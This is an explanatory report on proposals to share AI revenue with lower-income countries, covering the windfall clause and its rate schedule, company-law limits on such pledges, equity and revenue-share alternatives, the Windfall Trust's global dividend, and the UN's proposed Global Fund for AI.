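# An international fund to share AI revenue with poorer countries

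## What is being proposed, and why?

The proposed international fund would collect part of the income from artificial intelligence and spend it in lower-income countries. The money would come from frontier developers (companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that build the most advanced general-purpose AI models) or from the states that host them. In most versions the fund would belong to no single government.

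Researchers treat such a fund as a form of benefit-sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines benefit-sharing as "efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader ...". It uses the World Bank's threshold for low- and middle-income countries, a national income per head of $14,005 or less in 2023. That group includes both Ethiopia and China, which hosts frontier AI developers, so the designers of a fund "for lower-income countries" would still have to decide which of them should benefit.

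Dennis and colleagues list three things that the leaders in AI could share. The first is the means of building AI: computing power, trained people, data and knowledge of how to train a model. The second is access to finished systems, through cheaper subscriptions or models that anyone can download. The third is money, which a fund would distribute. The advantage of money is that recipients can spend it on the other two, or on something unrelated to AI that they need more.

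### Four design choices

Proposals for the fund differ over who pays. Firms could contribute directly, or governments could tax them and pass on the proceeds. Some advocates would also charge a wide range of companies other than frontier developers. *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova's essay for the Windfall Trust (a group that works on sharing AI wealth), also considers contributions from cloud providers, chipmakers and large companies that use AI to replace staff.

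A fund also needs a base, the quantity on which the payment depends. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* (UBI is universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone) includes a revenue share, a levy of 10–15% on a frontier developer's revenue above $1 billion. A company with sales of $50 billion would owe between $4.9 billion and $7.35 billion, even in a year when it lost money. If the levy were on profit, the company would owe nothing that year, and Yelizarova points out that firms can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. A fund could instead own equity and use the dividends, or it could charge for transactions: Equal Right suggests a tax on sales of AI chips and a royalty per token (a token is a fragment of text that a model processes) for training on public or scraped material.

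Payment can be a gift, a legally enforceable promise, or a tax. *The AI Pledge for Humanity* is at the least binding end of this range. Its signatories, including the former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the Nobel-winning economist Vernon Smith, promise to "invest meaningfully" from their AI-related earnings in unconditional cash payments, but it doesn't specify an amount. Taxes are much more binding, but they tend to stop at national borders. This is one reason Fuso Nerini, a researcher at Oxford's Environmental Change Institute (ECI), also looks to voluntary contributions from leading firms, according to ECI's *AI wealth should contribute to environmental and development goals*.

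The remaining choice is whether recipients get cash, access to AI, or capacity-building, which means paying for the skills, computing power, data and institutions that a country needs to use and adapt AI. Access is much less affordable in poor countries than in rich ones. In January 2025 a paid ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, and Dennis and colleagues estimate that a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in the poorest group of countries.

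People's preferences for how to share AI's gains depend on how the question is asked. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. Asked what they would want for their own community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. Asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67% chose cash sent straight to people, and 9% chose government grants or better services. The pollsters suspect that respondents want public services but don't trust their governments to run them (56% said they distrust their government). Respondents came from an online panel and two thirds were under 35, so the results are only weak evidence of world opinion.

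Four proposals recur in this debate:

- The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2020, is an advance commitment by AI firms to donate part of any extremely large profits.
- The Global Fund for AI is the recommendation of a UN advisory body in 2024.
- The global dividend is Yelizarova's term for regular cash payments to individuals across borders.
- The AI Growth Bond, which Casey, Roy and Rockall proposed in 2024, would have a public body buy shares along the AI supply chain. Dennis and colleagues sketch an international version.

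| Proposal | Who pays | Base | Binding? | What recipients get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Frontier developers that sign | Profit above a very high threshold | Optional to sign, binding afterwards | Open: cash or grants |
| Global Fund for AI | Governments and private donors | None; donors choose the amount | No | Capacity-building |
| Global dividend | AI firms, firms that use AI, or states | Undecided: equity, profits, access fees or taxes | Meant to be, through legal entitlements | Cash to individuals |
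| AI Growth Bond, international version | AI firms, through dividends on shares that a public body buys | Equity | As binding as any shareholding | Dividends across borders |

Of the schemes described here, only Equal Right's levy fixes a percentage of sales. An advantage of the Growth Bond is that its fund grows with the value of AI companies and so, presumably, with the disruption they cause. But somebody has to buy the shares first, and poorer countries are badly placed to do that.

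National plans would send no money abroad. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the United States take a 50% stake in leading AI companies and pay the returns to Americans. Advocates use the term "AI dividend" for both schemes like his and voluntary pledges.

### Three motives

Dennis and colleagues sort the reasons for benefit-sharing into three groups. The simplest is inclusive growth. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and at the current pace about 590 million still will in 2030. Using AI requires electricity, a device and a decent internet connection. Roughly a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, so the gains may reach rich countries first.

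Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection that a fund would be redundant. AI prices were falling fast when they wrote, and people in more than 150 countries had downloaded free models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. This is a good objection to a fund meant to widen access, but a weaker one to a fund that shares profits, because profits go to shareholders wherever users live.

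The next motive is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its own values and needs, without undue outside control. Cash payments to households do little to advance this. A country that wants its own engineers and its own rules needs capacity-building, on terms that leave it free to make its own choices. A donor might require recipients to use the donor's cloud service, or might withdraw support after a government has planned around it, and Dennis and colleagues warn that such a country could end up more dependent than before. The first two motives therefore favor different fund designs, and an advocate who cites both needs to explain how to split the budget.

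Geopolitical aims make up the third group. States at the frontier may share gains to win allies, to open markets for their companies, or to bring other countries into agreements on AI safety. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, gives the clearest example of the last. The author is the same Cullen O'Keefe who led the work on the windfall clause, and his model is "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 programme for promoting civilian nuclear power while limiting its dangers. The United States and its allies would lead a group of states that make three commitments:

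1. Each member regulates frontier AI at home, to standards aimed narrowly at global catastrophe.
2. The members that stand to gain most from AI pay into programmes that spread the gains, above all to members in the Global South.
3. All of them coordinate, through export controls on chips among other tools, so that outsiders cannot undercut the first two commitments.

The second commitment, benefit-sharing, compensates countries for what they lose by adopting regulation and export controls. States outside the group would lose access to the chips and data centres that frontier AI depends on. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to specify what they get, and the options he lists include subsidised access to models, capacity-building and cash.

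He also identifies defection as the weak point. A state might join, collect computing hardware or a copy of a model, and then leave. Money looks safer because a fund can stop future payments, whereas nobody can recall a copied model, though a government could still spend the money on chips. Drawing on research on AI races, Dennis and colleagues add that sharing technology may narrow the gap between leader and laggard, and so tempt the laggard into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

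Money could probably buy the cooperation of states with little AI industry to give up in such a bargain, but it may well be too little for a serious rival. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how Washington might use such transfers, separates benefit-sharing from power-sharing, which changes the balance between giver and receiver. If China halted its own frontier development in return for payments, it would have to trust the United States to keep paying once American power was overwhelming. The essay expresses doubt that ordinary benefits would be enough in that case. Poorer countries face a milder form of the same problem, because the payer can threaten to cut off a payment that rewards good behaviour.

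### The moral case

A rich state might pay into a fund out of strategic interest, but that doesn't show that anyone has a right to the money. Most campaigners for a fund believe that people have that right.

Proponents most often argue that AI is built on knowledge humanity accumulated together, so humanity should share the returns. *The AI Pledge for Humanity* relies on this common-inheritance argument. Equal Right goes further, arguing that AI companies have taken a collective asset, the world's accumulated writing, without consent or payment. Yelizarova proposes an exchange in which AI labs get broad copyright exemptions and the public gets a living income. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) had already described profit-sharing as compensation for the human labour behind training data. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 46% of respondents chose shared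 knowledge as the reason to share AI's gains, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose payment for personal data.

The most careful statement comes from Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the argument comes partly from within the AI industry. The paper argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies. One of its five arguments, called the global tree of knowledge, has two parts. First, generations have maintained science for common benefit, under a norm that those who use this shared knowledge also contribute to it. Second, a modern AI system needs inputs from an enormous number of living people, such as miners, teachers and taxpayers who fund research, and wages and taxes don't clearly repay them all.

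One objection goes back to the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people who merely happen to benefit from a public good don't owe anything for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers do more than that, because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell the result. That seems right. But they concede that Nozick's target was enforceable debts, and that a company might have a duty of fairness that nobody may force it to honour. On that view, the argument would support a pledge or a windfall clause but not a levy. Governments tax companies for much weaker reasons, so this concession will trouble only readers who share Nozick's doubts about taxation in general.

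A bigger difficulty is who should receive the money. If people have a claim because they contributed to AI, those who contributed more can claim more. This could favor English speakers, since so much of the leading models' training text is in English, which is partly why the models work best for them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace individual contributions, so the best practical course is to let benefits reach everyone. Even so, "everyone" includes people in rich places such as California, so the common inheritance argument supports a dividend for all of humanity but gives no particular reason to start with poorer countries such as Malawi.

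The rival argument is that as AI replaces labour, income moves from workers to the owners of AI companies, who are concentrated in a few countries, while the losses spread more widely. Dennis and colleagues note that many poorer countries compete on cheap labour, an advantage that automation could erode, and Yelizarova adds that their governments often lack the tax base to offset the losses. Some industry leaders also worry about concentration. Seger and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who said it would be a failure if most of AI's value went to a handful of West Coast companies, and they cite Demis Hassabis of DeepMind as wanting the benefits to reach all of humanity.

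This argument depends on a forecast, as Yelizarova says of her own scenario. It also supports compensation only for people whom AI has harmed, and they may not be the poorest. Equal Right's examples of displaced workers are lawyers, analysts and programmers. On this argument, a subsistence farmer with no job to lose to AI would have no claim to compensation.

The arguments for giving the money to poorer countries in particular are need and the unfairness of where people happen to be born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make both, noting that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and arguing that those with the power to help have a duty to do so when others fail to. But these arguments apply to any large fortune, from oil or software as much as from AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology has an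 unusually strong effect on a country's prospects, and that the transfers that ought to happen anyway are not happening. The case for a fund therefore has to combine need, which explains why poorer countries should receive the money, with common inheritance or concentrated gains, which explain why AI companies in particular should pay.

Capita's *The New Commons* argues for an AI dividend, but it also gives the standard case for letting developers keep much of what they earn, which is that people wouldn't take the risks of innovation without the chance of an enormous reward. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept part of this, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects creators' material interests as well as everyone's share in scientific progress, and because larger contributions can deserve larger returns. They reject only the claim that developers may keep all the benefits for themselves.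 They don't insist on a fund, since wide access at low prices could in principle fulfil the duty to share, but they doubt that markets alone will achieve this with a technology as far-reaching as AI.

No figure is given for a fair return, so whoever sets the base and the threshold decides what is fair. A clause that applies only to extraordinary profits would leave companies the normal rewards of invention, but no firm might ever earn enough to trigger it. Equal Right's levy would raise money much sooner, but some of it could come from companies whose investors have not yet earned anything back.

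## How much would AI firms owe, and what would bind them?

The windfall clause is the most detailed answer to both questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom floated the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): an AI firm could promise in advance to share with all of humanity any profit above some enormous sum, such as a trillion dollars a year. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned that suggestion into a formula and a legal argument. Their scheme has four steps:

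1. A firm signs a contract with a distributor, the body that will receive the money, before any company has a serious prospect of a windfall.
2. Each year the firm adds up its pre-tax profit, including that of its subsidiaries, and divides it by gross world product (the total value of goods and services that the world produces in a year).
3. The windfall function, a schedule of rates, turns that fraction into a sum owed.
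4. The firm pays the distributor, which spends the money for the benefit of humanity at large.

O'Keefe and colleagues call their function a proof of concept and say they aren't very confident that firms should adopt the clause at all.

### The windfall function

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. The rates first appeared in a shorter paper of the same name, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019). The table applies them to a firm whose profits equal 2% of gross world product, which is assumed to be $115 trillion, a round number near the present level.

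| Slice of profit (% of gross world product) | Rate | This firm's profit in the slice | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | $115 billion | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $1,035 billion | $10.35 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $1,150 billion | $230 billion |
| 10–100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $2,300 billion | $240.35 billion |

The firm would owe (0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.209% of gross world product, or about 10% of its profit.

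Today's specialist AI firms would owe nothing, even if they were very profitable. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's "struggle for profitability". The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at about $100 billion in July 2026. If a single firm had earned all of that and had no costs, its profit would still be below the $115 billion at which payments begin.

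Google's parent, Alphabet, would owe about $450 million if it signed the clause. It reported roughly $160 billion of pre-tax profit for 2025, and it would owe 1% of the roughly $45 billion above the first bracket. Most of Alphabet's profit came from advertising, but the clause counts all of a signatory's profit. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the only company with profits above the first bracket was the oil producer Saudi Aramco.

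The 1% bracket is mainly for practice. Its rate is roughly what a typical large American company already gives to charity. A firm that has paid small sums for years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound, and the distributor can set up its procedures while little money is at stake.

O'Keefe and colleagues measured profits against gross world product because AI could make the economy much larger, and a profit that looks like a windfall today might then look modest. The drawback is that the amount owed depends far more on how concentrated profits are than on their total. If one firm earned 9% of gross world product, it would owe about $1.85 trillion. If ten firms earned 0.9% each, the same total, they would owe about $92 billion between them. The clause would therefore raise very little if AI were hugely profitable but competitive.

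### Profit or revenue?

A revenue share would start paying immediately because it doesn't depend on profit. Todd puts 1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue at $1 billion a year. Sales are harder to disguise than profits, and a fund could plan its budget around them.

Sales are a poor measure of ability to pay. A 1% charge on revenue takes 2% of the profit of a firm with a 50% profit margin, but 20% of the profit of a firm with a 5% margin. A firm that is losing money has to borrow, raise capital or charge customers more, including customers in the countries that the fund is for. A charge on every firm's revenue also applies to the same spending several times when a software company buys from a frontier developer, which in turn rents computers from Google.

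A flat revenue share also takes relatively little from a firm with extreme profits. For a company that keeps 30% of its sales as profit, the windfall function raises more than a 1% revenue share only once profits pass about $1.3 trillion a year, but above that level it soon raises far more. A fund could use both, with a small revenue share now and the windfall function as insurance against an extreme outcome.

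O'Keefe and colleagues thought a third base, a firm's stock market value, was especially promising. Managers can't easily push it down without angering shareholders. As with revenue, though, a firm could have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

### Does company law allow the pledge?

Directors of an American company have to act in the company's interest, which limits how much of its money they can give away. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, where a large share of major American corporations are registered. Its courts rarely second-guess directors' business decisions and accept goodwill as a benefit to the company, but they require gifts to be "reasonable". To judge this, the courts use the federal cap on tax-deductible corporate donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the one Delaware case on this question, the courts approved a museum gift that one side valued at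 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15–17%.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court applying that standard should judge the pledge by its expected cost on the day of signing, even though the clause could end up costing hundreds of billions of dollars. In their example, a firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year back to 2019, those payments are worth $64.9 billion, so a 1% chance of having to make them costs $649 million. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave about two thirds as much. They compare the clause to the share options Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been worth $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion on them, but no one calls the grant improper, because it was reasonable when the board made it.

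This argument has since weakened. Assuming a 10% chance of the same profits, starting ten years from now, the same method gives an expected cost of about $170 billion, which a board could not call negligible. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this, conceding that signing alone could breach directors' duties if windfall profits "were imminent", so they describe the project as time-sensitive.

A court might still uphold the pledge, because the firm's expected profits grow along with its expected payments. However likely the windfall, the clause takes just under 10% of a $5 trillion profit in the paper's example. A firm earning 5% of gross world product would pay about 16% of its profit, which is still around the upper figure in the museum case. The argument that the pledge costs almost nothing is now weak, but the argument that it takes a tolerable share of a huge gain still has some force.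 Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. That gives them more room to make such a pledge than the ordinary companies in the 2020 analysis.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes it harder for the company to sign a pledge. Investors who buy shares after a company has signed know about the pledge and can pay less for them. Anthropic's new shareholders bought without a pledge in place, and any of them could challenge one. On O'Keefe and colleagues' reading of Delaware law, they would have three years from signing to do so. After that the pledge would be fairly secure, since courts are reluctant to cancel the rights of an innocent recipient.

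### Would firms sign?

A firm might sign a windfall clause to please its employees and customers, or to head off harsher taxes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found that signing could also make the race to build powerful AI less dangerous for the firms in it.

They added the clause to an existing model of such a race. Each firm has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would make the prize worthless for everyone. The model also includes "enmity", which is how bad a firm considers a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as its own victory) to 1 (as bad as the disaster).

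When firms know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If every firm pledges a share *t* of the prize to good causes, the pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*), where *d* is how bad the firms consider such a donation, on the same scale as enmity. Enmity falls because the payoffs of the winner and the losers end up closer together. If the firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.4, enmity falls to about 0.31 and safety rises to 0.64. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51, even after the donation.

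Bova and colleagues find that this holds quite widely. In their standard case of two firms that don't yet know who is ahead, both gain from pledging the entire prize if *d* is 0.4 or less. Firms will accept less appealing causes when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors. Once the firms know who is ahead, a leader that is still cutting corners on safety can always find a worthwhile clause if *d* is 0.5 or less. The leader might want to weaken a clause it signed earlier, but would usually rather keep that clause than have none.

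These results depend on some strong assumptions:

- The clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so one holdout, in any country, releases all the others.
- No firm can win a windfall without risking disaster. A leader so far ahead that it can afford full safety has nothing to gain from signing.
- The firms trust the winner to pay.

The size of the pledge also matters. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' function, a firm whose profits equal 2% of gross world product would owe about 10% of them. In the example above, a 10% pledge would raise safety only from 0.40 to 0.43, so the model supports a much more demanding clause than the one O'Keefe and colleagues propose. Firms in the model also care where the money goes, and are more willing to sign when they like the recipients.

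### Firmer ways to collect

Yelizarova argues that firms could sign a clause and still manipulate the threshold or put off reaching it indefinitely, and that a revived clause would need tighter definitions, stronger enforcement and outside pressure.

O'Keefe and colleagues have decent answers to the simpler ways a firm might avoid paying. Counting the whole corporate group's profits stops a firm from escaping by moving them to a subsidiary. Paying everything out as dividends first would be illegal, because a company must allow for its debts before it pays shareholders. Selling the AI to a company that hasn't signed achieves little, since the sale price is itself profit. Their answers to delay are weaker. Without breaking any rules, a frontier developer can spend each year's income on research and computing power for the next model, report little profit for a decade, and still become enormously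 valuable.

Enforcement is another worry, because a firm that owed serious money would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the firm should pay the distributor's legal fees and give it access to any AI that would help the firm in court. A firm might also drop its commitment. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues' main precedent from the AI industry was OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure, which limited the first investors' returns to a hundred times their investment. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

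**Equity stakes.** A fund that owns shares doesn't need to wait for a firm to declare a windfall, because its shares gain value as the firm does. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) add that a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company moves, whereas a government can tax only firms doing business in its territory. They know of no one who proposes relying on the rich to remain generous.

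Getting the shares is the hard part, because buying them is expensive and boards commonly use defensive measures to stop anyone from acquiring even 10–15% of a company. Yelizarova adds that a fund would have to move early, before it is clear whether the value will end up with AI developers, cloud providers, chipmakers or the companies that use AI. Share prices also swing. ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, reports that the funder Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 budget for one set of global health programmes from $175 million to $1 billion within seven months. The funder was counting on future money that depends on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets", so a fall in those valuations could shrink such a budget just as fast.

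Firms have begun to give equity voluntarily. *From Carnegie to Claude* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that Anthropic is committing 5% of its shares, perhaps $70 billion, to a new Public Benefit Fund. *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (KQED) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their own equity. The OpenAI Foundation, with $167 billion, is now the largest charity in the United States, according to *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (Slashdot, 2026). These sums are far larger than a 1% revenue share would raise soon. But an international fund would need shares that the donor no longer controls, and Anthropic's fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Digital Journal notes that, unlike a charitable foundation, it needn't pay out a minimum each year or publish tax returns.

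**Junior shares in trust.** On the day it signs, a firm could create a class of shares to be held by an independent trust. These shares would rank behind all others and pay out only after ordinary investors had made a very large return, so they would be worth little at first. This deals with the enforcement problem fairly well, since the recipients would already own their claim when the money arrived.

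A given claim on extreme profits costs investors the same whether it is a contract or a share, because either way it reduces their part of future profits. They might still prefer to back a rival that hasn't signed the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting a signatory sell new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits, but this opens a loophole. A start-up could sign, keep raising exempt money until the shares bound by the pledge were only 1% of the company, and then buy those shares back. Closing the loophole would require protecting the trust against dilution, and new investors would then bear the cost again.

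**A charge on companies that automate jobs.** Under Yelizarova's proposal, AI developers would give companies that replace staff with AI access to their best models only if those companies paid into a global fund. This would reach profits that AI creates outside the AI industry. She concedes that it depends on the developers acting together, and a developer that left out the condition would win customers. Somebody would also have to decide which jobs AI had replaced. A retailer that dismisses 10,000 people is easy to identify, but a new competitor that used AI instead of hiring people would pay nothing. This looks like the weakest of the three remedies, at least without governments behind it, and taxes raise problems of their own.

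The best combination is probably junior shares held in trust and protected against dilution, plus a small revenue share to provide income in the meantime. Both still require a firm to agree or a state to compel the firm.

### The Windfall Trust and its global dividend

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible distributors: a panel of experts making grants, teams applying AI to development goals, and a "Windfall Trust" with every living person as an equal beneficiary. They suggested setting up several trusts in different countries to guard against seizure by a government, and cutting off any that became corrupt.

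The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, took up the third idea in *The Windfall Trust*. The fund it describes would belong to all of humanity and pay out its income "starting with the most economically vulnerable", to build up a minimum income for everyone. In late 2024, the institute was turning the project into a separate organisation.

One reason to start with the poorest is that each person would get more. The $240 billion from the firm in the table would give everyone alive about $30 a year, or the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty about $340 each. The $1 billion from a revenue share would give those 700 million people $1.40 each, so a fund that size would have to start with the poorest people in a few places. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 64% of respondents favored serving the poorest regions first, even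 where AI hadn't caused the poverty.

Yelizarova models the global dividend on two funds that already pay cash. Alaska gives each resident an annual payment, typically $1,000 to $2,000, out of oil revenue, but the state can cut it when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects their entitlement. She wants the global dividend to be a protected right like the Cherokee one. She also warns against simply handing out shares. After the Soviet Union fell, Russia gave citizens vouchers for state companies, and many sold them cheaply to brokers because they needed the money.

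The Windfall Trust now works mainly on advice and planning. IACC's speaker profile *Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator" that helps governments, institutions and communities prepare for the economic effects of AI. It has published a catalogue of policy proposals, and its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* says it aims to help develop preparedness plans for individual countries. In July 2026, the trust and Partnership on AI brought together 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations in Washington, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*. They worked through two scenarios for AI's future and looked for steps worth taking in 2026 under either one.

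## What is the UN's Global Fund for AI, and where does it stand?

Unlike the windfall clause and the global dividend, the Global Fund for AI has the backing of the head of the United Nations. It would also require the least of AI companies, because it would run on donations, whereas a firm that signed a windfall clause would owe the money. By early December 2026 the UN had not set up the fund, and no government or company appears to have pledged anything to it.

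### From recommendation to appeal

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, recommended a fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country would have at least the basic means to use AI. It didn't promise access to the most advanced computing, which even the richest countries struggle to buy. Its examples were enough shared computing to train small and medium-sized models, such as one for training farmers in their own language, and curated data sets in fields where no company has a commercial reason to make them. Wendy Hall, a member of the body, argued that without such a fund the world would repeat its mistake on climate change, according to *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*. In her view, rich countries dealt with that problem for themselves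 and left poorer ones unable to do so.

In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that took up two of the advisory body's other ideas, a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue. The General Assembly settled the terms of both in August 2025, according to South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). On the fund, governments asked Guterres only for a report developing "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, taking the advisory body's recommendation into account. The United Nations now lists this task as completed, but that refers only to the report, which Guterres submitted in July 2025.

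Guterres called for the money at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying, "Our target is $3 billion" (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). He said in the speech that the General Assembly had encouraged him to call for the fund (Daily Tribune, 2026). The Compact's wording is weaker, since it requests options but doesn't commit anyone to choosing one.

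The fund was still only a proposal in July. At the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, urged governments to establish "the proposed Global Fund on AI" in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The dialogue's co-chairs recorded growing agreement that "sustained investment" was essential, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That wording doesn't oblige anyone to invest. Later that month Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

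The fund was still a proposal at the time of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica, says Guterres "has proposed" it. The summit's closing appeal urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also wanted regional pools of AI chips that would give every country some basic computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The fund will lose its main champion when Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The United States, home to most of the companies that could pay into the fund, opposes global governance of AI.

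### The network that did get started

Governments have made more progress on another, cheaper recommendation from the advisory body, a network of training and research centres through which the fund would spend part of its money. Saudi Arabia and Kenya held an event to promote the network in September 2025, according to Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*. *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (Zong, 2026) reports that the network opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with nearly 30 centres and organisations from 19 countries. Institutions from Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Kenya and several other countries signed its cooperation framework, as did the African Union.

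Zong's account comes from Fudan University in Shanghai, whose AI governance centre is a founding member and led the planning for the network's interim secretariat. This gives China early influence over how the network runs. Members can share courses, researchers and the computing they already have, but a centre in Guinea or Cambodia still needs someone to pay for equipment and staff. The UN can now fund such centres through the network, but it has no money to do so.

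### What the fund would buy

Guterres set out the design in the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966, 2025), which sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Tier 0 countries have unreliable internet and electricity, very few AI specialists and usually no national AI strategy. Tier 1 countries have some basic computing in universities or government offices and are trying out AI in fields such as health and farming. Tier 4 countries develop their own large models.

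The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. To reach tier 1, a country needs what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible" AI capacity, meaning a basic level of skills, computing, data and models, as well as a national strategy and some international collaboration. The fund would give grants because returns in these countries are too low, and the risks too high, to attract private investors. Once a country reaches tier 1, it should find it easier to get development loans, and the fund could eventually close.

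Guterres borrowed much of the procedure from global health. A typical grant might work like this:

1. The country draws up a plan for building its AI capacity.
2. An independent panel of technical experts reviews the plan.
3. A steering committee of donors, UN agencies and others, including representatives of the recipients, guides the decision.
4. The fund pays in instalments as the country reaches agreed milestones, and publishes the results each year.

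Each country's share would be small. The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, landlocked or small island developing countries. If $3 billion were split equally among them, each would get about $33 million, or $8 million a year for four years. With $1 billion, each would get about $11 million over the same period. The advisory body knew of a company in the Global South that spent $70 million on computing for a single three-month training run. The fund could therefore pay for training people and adapting existing models, but hardly for building new ones. If it supported fewer countries at first, each would get more, but the others would have to wait.

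Guterres also expects the minimum to be about the same size everywhere at first. This makes some sense for a national AI office or a first computing cluster, but much less for skills, because Ethiopia has more than 130 million people and Tuvalu has about 10,000.

The proposed Global Fund is much smaller than other AI funding that has been announced. In early 2025 a summit in Rwanda resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for Africa, and the European Union launched a €200 billion investment programme. Guterres argues that another fund is still needed because several of these announcements name no source for the money and many cover only one region. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing. This is a fair argument for a fund with worldwide coverage, but his own proposal has no secure source of money either.

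### Who would pay?

Voluntary contributions from governments and philanthropies would be the fund's "backbone". To bring in other money, Guterres suggests that development banks could lend alongside the fund, cryptocurrency exchanges could donate a small part of each trade, and creditor governments could cancel debts if the debtor spent the same amount on AI capacity.

The suggestion closest to a revenue share is a "voluntary digital infrastructure transaction contribution", in which a group of large technology platforms would donate perhaps 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". Raising $3 billion would take $30 trillion of transactions at the lower rate, about a quarter of gross world product, or $6 trillion at the higher rate. Over four years, that would be $7.5 trillion or $1.5 trillion a year.

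The amount raised would depend on which transactions count, which the proposal doesn't define. The combined revenue of two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, is about $100 billion a year, which would yield only $10 million to $50 million annually. Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined revenue of roughly $2 trillion in their 2025 financial years. If all five joined and counted all their revenue, they would give $200 million to $1 billion a year and take three to fifteen years to reach $3 billion.

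The base would be much larger if it included all payments through online marketplaces and payment companies, but these companies keep only a small part of what they handle. A payment company that keeps 0.3% of each transaction would give up a thirtieth of its revenue at the lower rate and a sixth at the higher. For such a company, the contribution would not be "virtually imperceptible to customers or shareholders", which is how Guterres describes it.

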